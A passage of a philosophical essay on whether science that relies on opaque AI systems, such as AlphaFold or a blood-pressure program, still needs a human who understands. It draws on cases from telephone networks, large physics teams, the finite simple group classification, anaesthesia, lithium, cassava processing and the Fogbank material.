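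AlphaFold2 is also an unusually favourable example. A protein's shape does not depend on anyone's values, and laboratories could measure it independently. With a classifier that sorts medical scans into healthy and suspicious, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed tumour. If testers score the classifier against doctors' past labels, they accept those doctors' decision without examining it. Koskinen's worry about hidden value judgements applies much more strongly here. Ortmann's conditions could still be met, but the testers would have to examine the labels as well as the score.

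Scholars also disagree about how much evidence of reliability is enough. Duede (2022) argues that a good track record cannot by itself justify the belief that a deep-learning model is reliable. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek ask for more than a track record in their theory of computational reliabilism, which also counts checks of the software, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, and expert judgement. Durán (2025) sorts the signs of reliability into three groups: the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific practice around it, and the social construction of reliability. Koskinen objects that Durán and Formanek ignore the difference between trust and reliance. Ortmann's requirement that the testers be trustworthy partly answers this objection.

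Heidari and Mohseni, replying to Ortmann, accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge. But they think people may depend on a human expert because someone in the community then still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. An AI system whose output nobody understands leaves a gap in the community's understanding, however reliable it is.

### Responsibility without full understanding

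In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Uwe Peters (2024) attacks step 5 instead. He points out that many AI systems in science, such as decision trees, are not opaque, and that they often do as well as opaque ones on well-structured data. For opaque systems, he argues that taking responsibility might mean either fully understanding how the system works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can do the second, but Koskinen's argument requires the first, which Peters thinks is far too demanding.

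Peters argues that responsibility does not require full understanding, and he gives two examples. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although they do not fully grasp why the child acts as it does, and the child's brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers, as Koskinen herself says, are not fully aware of their own thinking or of all their background assumptions. If responsibility required full understanding, Peters argues, nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions, including the researcher. He adds that AI companies could use such a requirement as an excuse to disown their products on the grounds that they are opaque.

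Koskinen answered in *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024). According to Peters, who quotes and replies to her in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), she accepts that developers can be morally and legally responsible for tools they do not understand, but holds that they lack informed epistemic responsibility. In her view, someone must be able to describe, when asked, the basis of a classification and the criteria for individual cases. Otherwise nobody can vouch for the value judgements in it.

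This deals with the child, since paying for a broken window doesn't enable a parent to vouch for the child's account of how it broke. The researcher is a harder case for Koskinen, and most of the later exchange is about it. Koskinen says that scientists can make public everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid. Peters asks what "everything" includes, and describes a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques in one region of the brain on a scan and citing her training on thousands of scans and her excellent record. If that is enough, he says, an opaque system could offer something similar. Existing tools can highlight the features of an image that most affected a classification. Developers can then test whether those features mattered, for example by masking them to see whether performance drops.

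Other people can judge a scientist's stated reason on its merits. Peters is right that the reason may not be what caused the belief, but this matters less than he suggests. Doctors already know how plaques are connected with Alzheimer's, so the plaques support the diagnosis however the neuroradiologist reached it. The same is true when a program highlights them. But if the program highlights a faint texture that no doctor has ever associated with the disease, nobody could explain why the texture is a sign of it, even if the developers may be able to prove that the texture drove the classification. The comparison with human experts therefore holds only when a system relies on features whose significance people already understand. When the system has found something new, only an independent test can support the claim.

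Besides reliability, Peters asks that experts verify the model, scientists help design it, developers monitor it, and its explanations be understandable and reasonably faithful to what it does. He also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so research using opaque AI might deserve somewhat less trust than purely human research. In Koskinen's argument, a person either can take informed responsibility or can't. If this responsibility comes in degrees, step 5 shows only that people can take less of it for opaque AI than for older instruments.

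More recent work has mostly looked for a substitute for human responsibility. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, agrees with Peters that human minds are often opaque to one another. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) suggests why people tolerate this opacity: reputation and sanctions constrain human researchers, but AI agents face neither. It proposes making each step of an AI agent's work observable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* would require agents to have some of the qualities of a good witness: demonstrable competence, openness to falsification and honesty. *Foundation models for research* (2025) is closer to Koskinen, and would reserve trust for people and their organisations so that it stays clear who is responsible. None of these proposals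 requires a human who fully understands the system.

### Can science know what no scientist knows?

Ortmann and Peters ask when scientists may rely on an opaque system. Whether its output counts as scientific knowledge is another matter. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, presents the difficulty as a trilemma, three claims that each look plausible but cannot all be true:

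1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows in a suitable way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it and no human has any way of getting at it.

If AlphaFold's predictions follow from some principle inside the network, that principle is strongly opaque. The third claim then implies that the principle is not scientific knowledge, and the second implies that the predictions are not scientific knowledge either, which contradicts the first claim.

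Zakharova defends the first claim by arguing that scientists already treat the predictions as knowledge. In one drug-discovery project, researchers used software to generate molecules that would fit a predicted protein shape. They tested the chosen molecules in the laboratory but not the shape itself. However, according to *AlphaFold two years on*, crystallographers often use the predictions as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data. This works only if a prediction closely resembles the real structure, and it has worked where every model from the public database had failed. So experiments do test some of the predictions, though only a tiny fraction of the 200 million that now exist.

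*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* supports the second claim with the example of black holes. Their existence was scientific knowledge decades before anyone photographed one, because it followed from general relativity. By contrast, an excellent record of guessing which discoveries will win Nobel Prizes would not give someone scientific knowledge. Zakharova argues that knowing AlphaFold is right in a certain percentage of cases is not enough either, just as people who know the odds of a lottery do not know that their own ticket will lose.

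The lottery comparison is weak because every ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold2 works from the sequence of the particular protein, and its confidence scores separate its better predictions from its worse ones. The error rates are a more serious obstacle to knowledge. A biologist who accepts the exact position of an amino acid with a score above 90 will be wrong by more than 2 ångströms about one time in ten, and few people would call that knowledge. A biologist can much more plausibly know the protein's overall shape.

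Zakharova keeps the first two claims and rejects the third, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird. Bird holds that "scientific knowledge" means what science as an institution knows, much as an organism can do things that no single cell does. A result can be known in this sense even if no individual currently knows it, for example when everybody has forgotten it but it is still in a journal. On Zakharova's reading, Bird sets three conditions: the output must be a proposition, science must have ways of filtering out false outputs, and the outputs must feed into further research or into what society does.

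The predictions meet these conditions fairly easily. They are claims about shapes, researchers have tested the system that makes them, and other researchers build on them. Zakharova also argues, much less convincingly, that the network's hidden principle meets the conditions, because it shapes which proteins and drugs scientists pursue. She grants that the network may contain no true principle of folding and may depend on shortcuts that happen to work, in which case there is nothing there for science to know. A mechanism can also affect decisions without being known. The expansion of mercury guided doctors' decisions through their thermometers whether or not the doctors had a theory of it, and it became part of scientific knowledge when somebody worked it out.

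Bird's account gives Zakharova less support than she needs, as she partly acknowledges. Bird says that knowledge comes to play its social role mainly through people's access to it. A forgotten article still meets this standard because anybody can read it, and the predictions meet it because they are in a public database. A principle that no human could ever access would not meet it. Zakharova calls her position a more radical version of Bird's, in which human access no longer matters.

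An easier way out of the trilemma is to loosen the second claim so that a prediction can also be knowledge if a well-tested method produced it from enough good data. Zakharova objects that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable, without saying how its predictions relate to an underlying principle. But knowing a protein's shape may require only established reliability. The missing principle would explain why the protein has that shape, and one can know the shape without that explanation.

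### What is left of premise 1

For knowledge, then, the versions of premise 1 that require someone to understand the result or the machine are too strong. Hardwig's version needs amending too. When a biologist relies on a prediction for a protein that nobody has studied, the only evidence anyone has about that protein's shape is its sequence and the system's prediction. But people also have evidence about the system. The defensible requirement is that someone has good grounds for thinking the source reliable in cases like this one, and can state those grounds and answer for them. Some philosophers would drop even this requirement, because they hold that a belief is knowledge whenever a reliable process produced it, whether or not anybody has checked the process. But Hardwig's formula is about having good reasons, and an unchecked process gives nobody a reason to rely on it.

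Schmidt and colleagues' worry about high-stakes medicine has some force for a single patient. A doctor who knows only that a program is right 97% of the time cannot tell whether her patient is one of the exceptions, and understanding the disease might help. High stakes require stronger evidence, and understanding is one way to provide it. Better testing might be another, by showing which patients the program gets wrong.

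Under this weaker requirement, a patient's chain is sound if the program that sets her blood-pressure target has done well in a good trial and the statisticians who ran the trial can defend it for patients like her, even though nobody can explain why her target is 124. To show that a chain running through AI is unsound, the argument about the last link now needs a case in which nobody has properly tested the system for the way people use it, or in which no independent test is possible.

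Understanding is different, because a reliable source is not enough to provide it. Biologists could look up correct shapes indefinitely without learning why a given sequence folds as it does. The human who understands still need not come earlier in the chain. Lackey's teacher could read out an explanation that she did not follow, and a bright pupil might follow it. But someone has to grasp the explanation for there to be any human understanding in the chain.

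How much is missing depends on what people want to understand. A biologist with a good predicted structure may be able to explain why a drug fits one protein and not another. That is real understanding of how the drug works, even if she doesn't know why the protein folds into that shape or how the network predicted it.

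## Past systems in which every part had its expert

Premise 2 is that past chains of reliance had a human who understood. A common reply is that nobody has ever understood the whole of a telephone network, a large physics experiment or the longest proof in mathematics. That is true, but a defender of the premise can make the weaker claim that somebody understood each part. This claim fits the telephone network and the experiment well, but the proof less well.

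### Who knows how a telephone works?

In *Designing Engineers* (1994), Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled a conference on technological literacy where a sociologist complained that fewer than 20% of people knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered uneasily whether he did, in a passage that Surfing Complexity's *active knowledge* (2023) reprints. He could picture a diaphragm vibrating as someone spoke and driving a coil back and forth in a magnetic field. But he doubted that even the sociologist knew how the network chose a route for a long-distance call, how its algorithms suppressed echoes, how rival companies shared the same network, or what repair people do when they climb a telephone pole. He was fairly confident that no single person knows how all the ingredients of the system "work together to keep each of our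 phones functioning" (quoted in Newberry, *Engineers and Technological Literacy*, 2007).

Almost everything on Bucciarelli's list is somebody's job. Engineers designed the echo algorithms, and the repair people know what they do up the pole. He shows that there is too much for one person to know, which is far from showing that there were parts nobody knew.

Bucciarelli's own solution was to redefine "knowing how it works" as knowing how to do something with the telephone, according to one's needs and responsibilities. A caller and a repairer then both know how it works, in different ways. This definition makes premise 2 too easy to satisfy, though it may be a sensible account of what people need from day to day. A doctor who can use the blood-pressure program would count as knowing how it works, and so would nearly everyone who uses any AI system. The argument about the last link depends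 on someone being able to explain the system, and most callers cannot explain why the line echoes.

Newberry, who teaches engineering and has worked on aircraft structures, describes how engineers get by with partial knowledge. They prefer components that are complicated inside and simple outside, so that users need to know only what goes in and what comes out. Why those inputs produce those outputs is "somebody else's problem". Newberry can explain in theoretical detail how most of the systems in a car work, but he still puts blind faith in his mechanic when his own car goes wrong. The method depends on somebody else understanding the component, and an engineer who treats it as a black box normally assumes that its makers do.

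### Ninety-nine physicists and one number

Hardwig's example, a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, shows how far the work behind a single result can be divided. The team fired a beam of high-energy light into liquid hydrogen and measured how often this produced charmed particles, which exist only very briefly. William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work to Hardwig. The experiment was one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. It took about 50 person-years to make the equipment and improve the accelerator at Stanford, and then some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. To analyse the data, the team split into five groups by region. They looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles.

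The West Coast group had 40 physicists and technicians, who spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same pace, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, or seven working lives of 40 years each. Even a physicist who could work that long alone would have gained little, because Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years.

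Hardwig says many of the authors would not even know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article. For example, the team based its main result on the 37 of 47 events that survived all of the "cuts", the rules by which physicists throw out doubtful cases. An author who had spent the experiment keeping a detector running might have had no idea why the figure was not 40. But Bugg also said that the people who had worked most closely on the data, and so understood most about it, wrote the first draft. The team then met to argue about how they had analysed the data and how to present it, and an author who was puzzled by the 37 could have asked then. This makes the team more like Boyd's well-run repair shop than the badly run one.

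Teams have since become much larger. In the spring and early summer of 1983, the same journal published 42 articles on particle physics, and only five of them had more than 40 authors. In 2015 the two largest experiments at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors, about 50 times as many as the charm paper. In a team that large, it is harder to find the person who knows how a number was produced, and everyone can more easily assume that such a person exists, but the team's size doesn't mean that any part lacks an expert.

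### The enormous theorem

Even mathematicians cannot check everything, and they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). They do this even though a proof ought to be the easiest kind of result for one person to understand completely, since all the reasons are on the page.

The extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing any two in succession gives a transformation in the collection, and each can be undone by one in the collection. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, 16 infinite families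 of groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Much of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but it had a large gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a further 1,221 pages. For two decades, mathematicians who used the theorem relied on an incomplete proof. Nobody had the necessary evidence, in Hardwig's sense, though those who took Gorenstein's word had good reasons to believe that somebody did.

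By then the proof was scattered over hundreds of articles, its authors were growing old, and few younger mathematicians were learning to follow it. This also worried the experts, and Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a second-generation proof while there were still people who could do it. The new proof would be more unified than the first and collected in one series of books. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein died.

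In October 2026, Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had checked the first-generation proof by computer. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which spent 24 days rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Most of the problems this exposed were small, such as misprints, but 34 were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on.

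Cook (2026) defines "unbalanced" in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. For any group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is a smaller group inside G of the kind that allows G to be broken down.) Let t be an involution, an element that does something when applied once but nothing when applied twice. Let C(t) be the set of all elements of G that give the same result whether applied before or after t. Then G is unbalanced if, for some t, O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G). The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups.

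John Walter published a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem in 1986. His argument depended on the claim that a certain operation on groups never leads out of a certain family, which the agents found to be false. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, applying the operation to the group PSL₂(49) gives a group that the family expressly excludes. Borrowing from the second-generation proof would have meant checking a great deal of new material, so the team consulted Lyons and Solomon instead. The mathematicians worked out another route using a theory Solomon had put forward in 1976, and Axiom's system proved the new result this route needed. Both the theorem and the classification are true.

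For 40 years, the human author of this part of the proof could have explained it to anyone who asked, but one step of the explanation was wrong. Hardwig would still count Walter as an expert, but Walter did not fully understand why his theorem was true, though he may have understood nearly all of it. Naming an expert for each part is therefore not enough to establish Premise 2.

Even so, the classification is closer to the charm experiment than to a system that nobody understands. In both cases of failure, people could say what was missing, and people with the right training could supply it, in one case with a machine's help. Aschbacher himself thought it impossible to write a very long and complicated argument without mistakes. If he was right, a defender of premise 2 should never have claimed that human experts understood every step of such an argument correctly. A more reasonable claim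 is that each part had someone who could follow an objection and respond to it.

### Delegating attention and delegating comprehension

In February 2026, some software engineers argued about whether AI had changed any of this. One of them, Lorin Hochstein, brought together several of the others' posts and Bucciarelli's telephone example in *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, on the blog Surfing Complexity. Hochstein's own example was the old interview question of what happens when you type a web address into a browser and press Enter. A good candidate might describe how the browser finds the right server, but few could also explain how the operating system detects the keypress, how the laptop encodes its Wi-Fi signal and how the transistors in the chip carry out logic. When Brendan Gregg interviewed engineers at Netflix, he kept asking deeper questions until candidates ran out of answers,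 to see whether they would admit it or bluff.

Hochstein agreed with Simon Wardley that it is dangerous to build things without understanding the mechanisms underneath. But Hochstein also accepted Bruce Perens's point that this had in a sense already happened. Many developers have fundamentally wrong ideas about how processors and operating systems work. Hochstein concluded that knowledge of complex technology will always be partial, and that AI will make this worse, "but it's a situation that we've been in for a long time".

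Wardley replied in the comments that the problem had never been individuals failing to understand the entire chain. An executive who never looks at code relies on people who do. The chief technology officer can read it, the engineering managers used to write it, and the senior developers review what the juniors write. Wardley said the executive has delegated attention, but comprehension stays somewhere in the chain. Developers have also always delegated work to libraries and compilers, which other people understood. He argued that when developers use code from a language model, they delegate the comprehension as well. The model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards, but in his view this is not the reasoning behind the code, and nobody has learned anything by writing the code. Tristan Isham similarly said that somebody once knew each part.

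Wardley's distinction is more useful here than Hochstein's observation that partial knowledge is an old condition. Hochstein is right, but his examples, like Bucciarelli's, are lists of specialisms. Someone who cannot explain how a laptop encodes its Wi-Fi signal can find an engineer who can. Another commenter said that in the older arrangement, you needed to know only how the other parts were supposed to behave, and if one didn't, you reported it to the people who knew that part. A third, who said that language models now wrote his code, asked which part he was supposed to master. On Hochstein's account, he has only become a little more ignorant, while on Wardley's, the other engineers have lost the person they would have reported faults to.

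Wardley's contrast is less sharp than it looks, though, because he applies two standards. He says that comprehension of older systems exists in the chain "or is at least notionally recoverable", but that comprehension of code from a language model is lost. Such code is still written in a programming language, and a good developer can often read it and work out what it does. If recoverable understanding is enough for a forgotten program from 1995, it should also be enough for one that a model wrote. Wardley needs to show that developers can't recover this understanding with feasible effort, or that they no longer do, but he doesn't supply the necessary evidence about how people work with AI-written code.

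He could answer that recovering an old program means finding reasons that a person once had, whereas the new one may have no such reasons to find. This difference has some weight, because if a human wrote a program, a human once understood at least the part they wrote, which is evidence that another could. An engineer lacks that evidence for a program that no human wrote. The lack matters more when the program is long and strange than when it is short and tidy enough for the engineer to simply read.

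### Joins between parts, and authors who have left

Even if somebody once knew each part, nobody may have known how the parts fit together, which was the trouble with the badly run repair shop and the climate models. Engineers try to avoid this trouble by giving each component a simple interface, but they do not always succeed. Peter Ludemann, commenting on Hochstein's post, described working on an early digital telephone switch, the DMS-100, in 1977. He and his colleagues planned to build it in layers, each hiding the details of the one below. They failed because older equipment exchanged signals in ways that were full of special cases.

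So the company lent them a veteran telephone engineer called George. All day, programmers went to his office to ask what would happen if one kind of device, connected to another in a particular way, sent a certain series of signals. George thought for a bit or looked in one of his binders, and they wrote his answer into the code. The connections between the parts also had an expert, but George was the only one this team had.

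Modern software may have joins that nobody could learn in this way. Zietsman writes in *Wardley Was Right* that Wardley later asked how anyone could maintain a "chain of comprehension" over a billion lines of code. Zietsman first answered that people could write precise specifications of what the code should do and have a computer test the code against them. Wardley agreed, except about the specifications. Zietsman came to accept that they work within a single service, where one team knows what it wants, but not across a very large system. The number of situations to specify grows with the product of the features and their interactions, and nobody is responsible for saying what should happen when several services fail in a particular order. Organisations of that size therefore check general properties, such as whether the system still responds quickly enough. The people who run such checks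 understand the check but may have no idea why the system passes it, and adding more experts on the parts would not by itself change that.

The classification also depends on combining many separate results. A separate team, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Warwick, has used AI to translate four of the classification's main early theorems into a form a computer can check. For the last of these, the team's system built a network of 30,298 mathematical statements with 186,187 dependencies between them, in chains up to 458 levels deep, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The original papers, written in different decades, used different notation and left different assumptions unstated. The system had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic works, the kind of mismatch that can lead a mathematician who understands both papers to make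 a mistake when combining them.

Ludemann also had to connect the new switch to a switchboard from 1894, because telephone companies hated to retire equipment that they had already paid off. By then, nobody could have asked its designers about it. Understanding can outlast the people who made the equipment only if others learn how it works or the records are good enough to learn from. Wardley concedes that many organisations find it hard to preserve this understanding for old software, and calls this the legacy problem. Even without AI, an owner who has a program but neither its authors nor any useful notes is relying on something that no one currently understands.

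Isham's "once" is important because, even if somebody knew each part when it was new, today's user may have nobody to ask. The classification was close to this position. Lyons and Solomon were available in 2026 to help repair an argument from 1986, but a team that found the same error in 2060 would probably have had to work from the papers alone, and might have taken much longer to find a way round it.

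Premise 2 is most defensible, then, as the claim that when people built a complicated thing, each part usually had someone who could explain it, even if nobody could explain how every part connected to the others and some of the explanations later proved faulty or were forgotten. This is much weaker than saying that past chains always ended in a human who understood. On this weaker claim, AI could still bring something new, namely parts that no human has ever understood, unless people were already relying on such things long before computers.

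## Past practices that nobody understood

Long before computers, people relied on practices that nobody understood, sometimes when their lives depended on them. Doctors used some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and cooks made poisonous roots safe to eat without knowing what the poison was. These cases are a bigger problem for premise 2 than the telephone network or the physics team, because no specialist had the explanation.

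### Ether and lithium

In 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, showed surgeons that a patient who breathed ether could sleep through an operation. Nobody knew why ether worked, but doctors soon learned how to use it. By the end of 1847 John Snow, in London, had described five degrees of etherisation, which a careful observer could tell apart by watching the patient.

The first influential theory came around 1900, when Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more readily a substance dissolves in fat, the stronger an anaesthetic it tends to be. They concluded that anaesthetics act on the fatty material in cells. *Windows to Consciousness* describes how researchers later turned from fats to proteins, and then to circuits of neurons. It puts the number of patients who now have a general anaesthetic at over 300 million a year.

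The explanation of how anaesthetics work is still incomplete. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* describes much research on channels in nerve cell membranes, but says it is unclear which molecular targets matter most in the clinic. Anaesthetics differ in chemical structure and in what they act on, yet they all cause unconsciousness. *Common functional mechanisms underlying dynamic brain network changes across five general anesthetics*, a study of rats, says it is still unclear what they have in common.

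Since Snow's time, doctors have judged whether anaesthesia worked largely by patients' responses and memory. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, explains that anaesthetics usually disrupt the coordination between neurons without silencing the brain, so a patient who does not respond and remembers nothing afterwards may still have had some conscious experience. Doctors knew when a patient was moving or screaming, but without a theory of consciousness they could not be sure that a quiet patient felt nothing.

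Lithium has a similar history. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed manic patients. He had come to it through a theory, which later researchers abandoned, that mania was poisoning by a substance the body produces. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* credits Mogens Schou with the first clinical study, in 1954, and says that how lithium works is still not fully known.

Researchers have had some promising explanations of how lithium works. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* is by a scientist whose laboratory worked on two of them. In the 1980s the laboratory found that, in bipolar patients whose mood was stable, ordinary doses of lithium completely blocked a rise in cyclic AMP, a chemical that carries signals inside cells. But if lithium worked mainly by this pathway, drugs that targeted it more precisely should also work, and nobody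 has managed to develop one. Another theory, that lithium deprives overactive neurons of a substance called inositol, dominated the research for two decades.

Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, review many more candidates, including effects on the immune system and the body clock, and do not settle on one. There may be no single mechanism. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* attributes the benefit to several converging effects inside cells. Doctors do know that the range of useful doses is narrow and that lithium can harm the kidneys, so they measure how much is in the patient's blood.

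Heidari and Mohseni use both drugs to answer the objection that insisting on human understanding would cost lives. They accept that doctors may use a treatment that has passed clinical trials before anyone fully understands it, "as general anesthesia was for more than a century and lithium still is". They say the scientific record should then label the treatment as verified but not yet understood, and researchers should give priority to explaining it. Their wording slightly overstates how well anaesthesia is understood today, since part of the explanation is still missing. Their concession rules out the strict reading of premise 2. In 1850, neither a patient's surgeon nor the best physiologist in Europe could have told her why ether worked.

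### Bitter cassava

Ether works within minutes, so a surgeon can see whether it has worked. The benefit of processing bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide, is much harder to see. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes the practice in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. The work takes a good part of a woman's day.

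Henrich imagines a cook who wants to know which of these steps she really needs. She tries only boiling the roots, and finds that the bitter taste has gone and nobody is sick, so she drops the other steps and saves herself hours of work. She would have done better to copy her mother, because boiling leaves some of the poison behind. After years of eating these roots, her family may develop thyroid trouble or damaged nerves, which she would have little reason to connect with the cassava. Henrich points out that the Portuguese took cassava from South America to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem there.

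This chain of reliance goes back from daughter to mother for many generations, and probably nobody in it ever knew what all the steps were for. In Henrich's view, nobody needed to know. People made small changes, often for poor reasons or none, and the changes that helped tended to survive because others copied whoever was doing well. The evidence that the method worked lay in the health of whole communities, and nobody had collected it. In Hardwig's terms, each cook had good reasons to rely on her elders, even though they had no better reasons for trusting the method than she did.

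The early cooks may have understood more than Henrich allows. Bitterness is a rough guide to how poisonous a root is, and somebody may have had a sensible reason for trying to wash the bitterness out. Nobody wrote down any such reasons, so it is hard to know how much of the method came from reasoning and how much from luck and copying.

### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to separate the two in an experiment published in 2019. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the student could slide in or out. The wheel rolls faster when the weights are close to the axle, because it is easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

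The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain also saw the previous student's last two wheels and their scores. Students earned more if the next person did well, so they had a reason to pass on good wheels. After the five attempts, each student took a ten-question test. Each question asked which of two wheels would reach the bottom first.

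The wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour on the first students' last attempt (about 29 seconds a run) to 145.7 by the end of the chains (about 25 seconds). The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. Yet the students at the end of the chains understood the wheel no better than those at the beginning, and their average test score was about a tenth of a point lower.

In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to how fast the wheels improved. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only six received one that covered both factors, and 18 received one that covered neither. A theory about one factor improved students' answers on that factor but worsened them on the other, probably because they tried only the kinds of wheel that fit the theory.

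Critics reply that the students were still reasoning about the wheel. Olivier Morin, of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, praised the experiment in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but said that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided arrangements that were bad for both acceleration and speed. Derex and colleagues accept this. Students who inherited no theory did better than chance on the test, and their intuitions narrowed the search to promising wheels. The experiment could not show whether those intuitions came from schooling, experience or something innate.

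The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues go further, arguing that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects will act on one another, drives this kind of improvement, and that copying mostly gives people something to reason about. When they repeated part of the experiment in 2021, the students' understanding improved along with the wheel. Because the two results conflict, it would be rash to say that technology usually improves without any gain in understanding. But premise 2 is doubtful even if Osiurak is right, because having a few sound intuitions about weights is far from understanding why the wheel is fast.

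The experiment differs from the history it is meant to model because Derex and his colleagues knew the physics and could have explained it to any student. The first people to make bows or detoxify cassava had nobody who could explain why their methods worked.

### Fogbank

This sort of ignorance also occurs in modern industry, where the human body is not partly to blame as it is in medicine. One case involves a classified material, code-named Fogbank, in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines.

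The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American stockpile, began a programme in 2000 to extend the life of the W76, and needed more Fogbank. The main plant had closed in the 1990s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. NNSA considered a substitute that was easier to make in 2000 but rejected it, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

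The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year after it was due. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to deal with the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the plant that assembles the warheads on standby.

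GAO said that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. NNSA denied this in August 2009, in answers that appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said that it "did not lose the recipe" and that it had run into the difficulties anyone would expect when building a complicated production line from scratch without the people who had built the last one. It added that the problems were over and the new material was at least as good as the old.

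Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, published an account the same year that makes the disagreement look less important. Investigators had traced the trouble to an impurity. The original product contained it and the rest of the process depended on it, but the original makers never knew that it mattered. The new plant removed more of the impurity, which made the material worse. NNSA could therefore have had the complete old recipe and still not have known how to make Fogbank.

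In 1985, the people who made Fogbank understood most of it. But like the Amazonian cooks, they did not know why their procedure worked. It depended on an impurity, and nobody found out until the procedure changed. Bringing them all back from retirement would have helped the new team with a great deal, but they could not have told the team about the impurity.

The Navy also depended on a material it could not fully explain. It strongly preferred Fogbank to a substitute because Fogbank had worked in nuclear tests, and in 2000 the computer models at Los Alamos were not good enough to show that another material would behave in exactly the same way. The test record was little help in deciding which changes were safe. By 2007 the models had improved enough for NNSA to seriously consider the substitute.

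### What people understood instead

In all these cases, people did not know the mechanism, or an important part of it, but they were relying on more than luck. An anaesthetist who cannot say how a drug causes unconsciousness still understands the practice of anaesthesia well enough to explain why a frail patient needs less of the drug, notice when something is going wrong, and adjust the dose. Psychiatrists understand the trials that showed lithium works, and can recognise when a patient has had too much. NNSA's engineers did not know what was wrong with the new Fogbank, but they knew what the material had to do and could tell that it wasn't doing it.

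The cassava cooks understood the least. They could carry out and teach every step, but they could not say which steps could be skipped, and the poisoning that followed a mistake was so slow that it was hard to trace to the mistake. They were safe as long as they kept the method unchanged, but people in Africa had the plant without the method and so lacked this protection.

Nobody else had the explanation in any of these cases either. Morton knew as much as anyone alive about why ether works, so the patients who relied on him did not also have to trust someone better informed.

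It is not obvious whether AI leaves people better or worse off than this. The 68-year-old woman whose blood-pressure target of 124 comes from a program is in some ways better placed than Morton's patients. Statisticians can try the program on thousands of old records before any doctor uses it, whereas surgeons took up ether before anyone had run a controlled trial. Its developers can also test it with parts removed, as AlphaFold2's developers did, which nobody can do so freely with a patient's brain. And if the program's workings do capture why 124 is right, an explanation already exists that people might one day learn, but in 1846 somebody still had to discover one.

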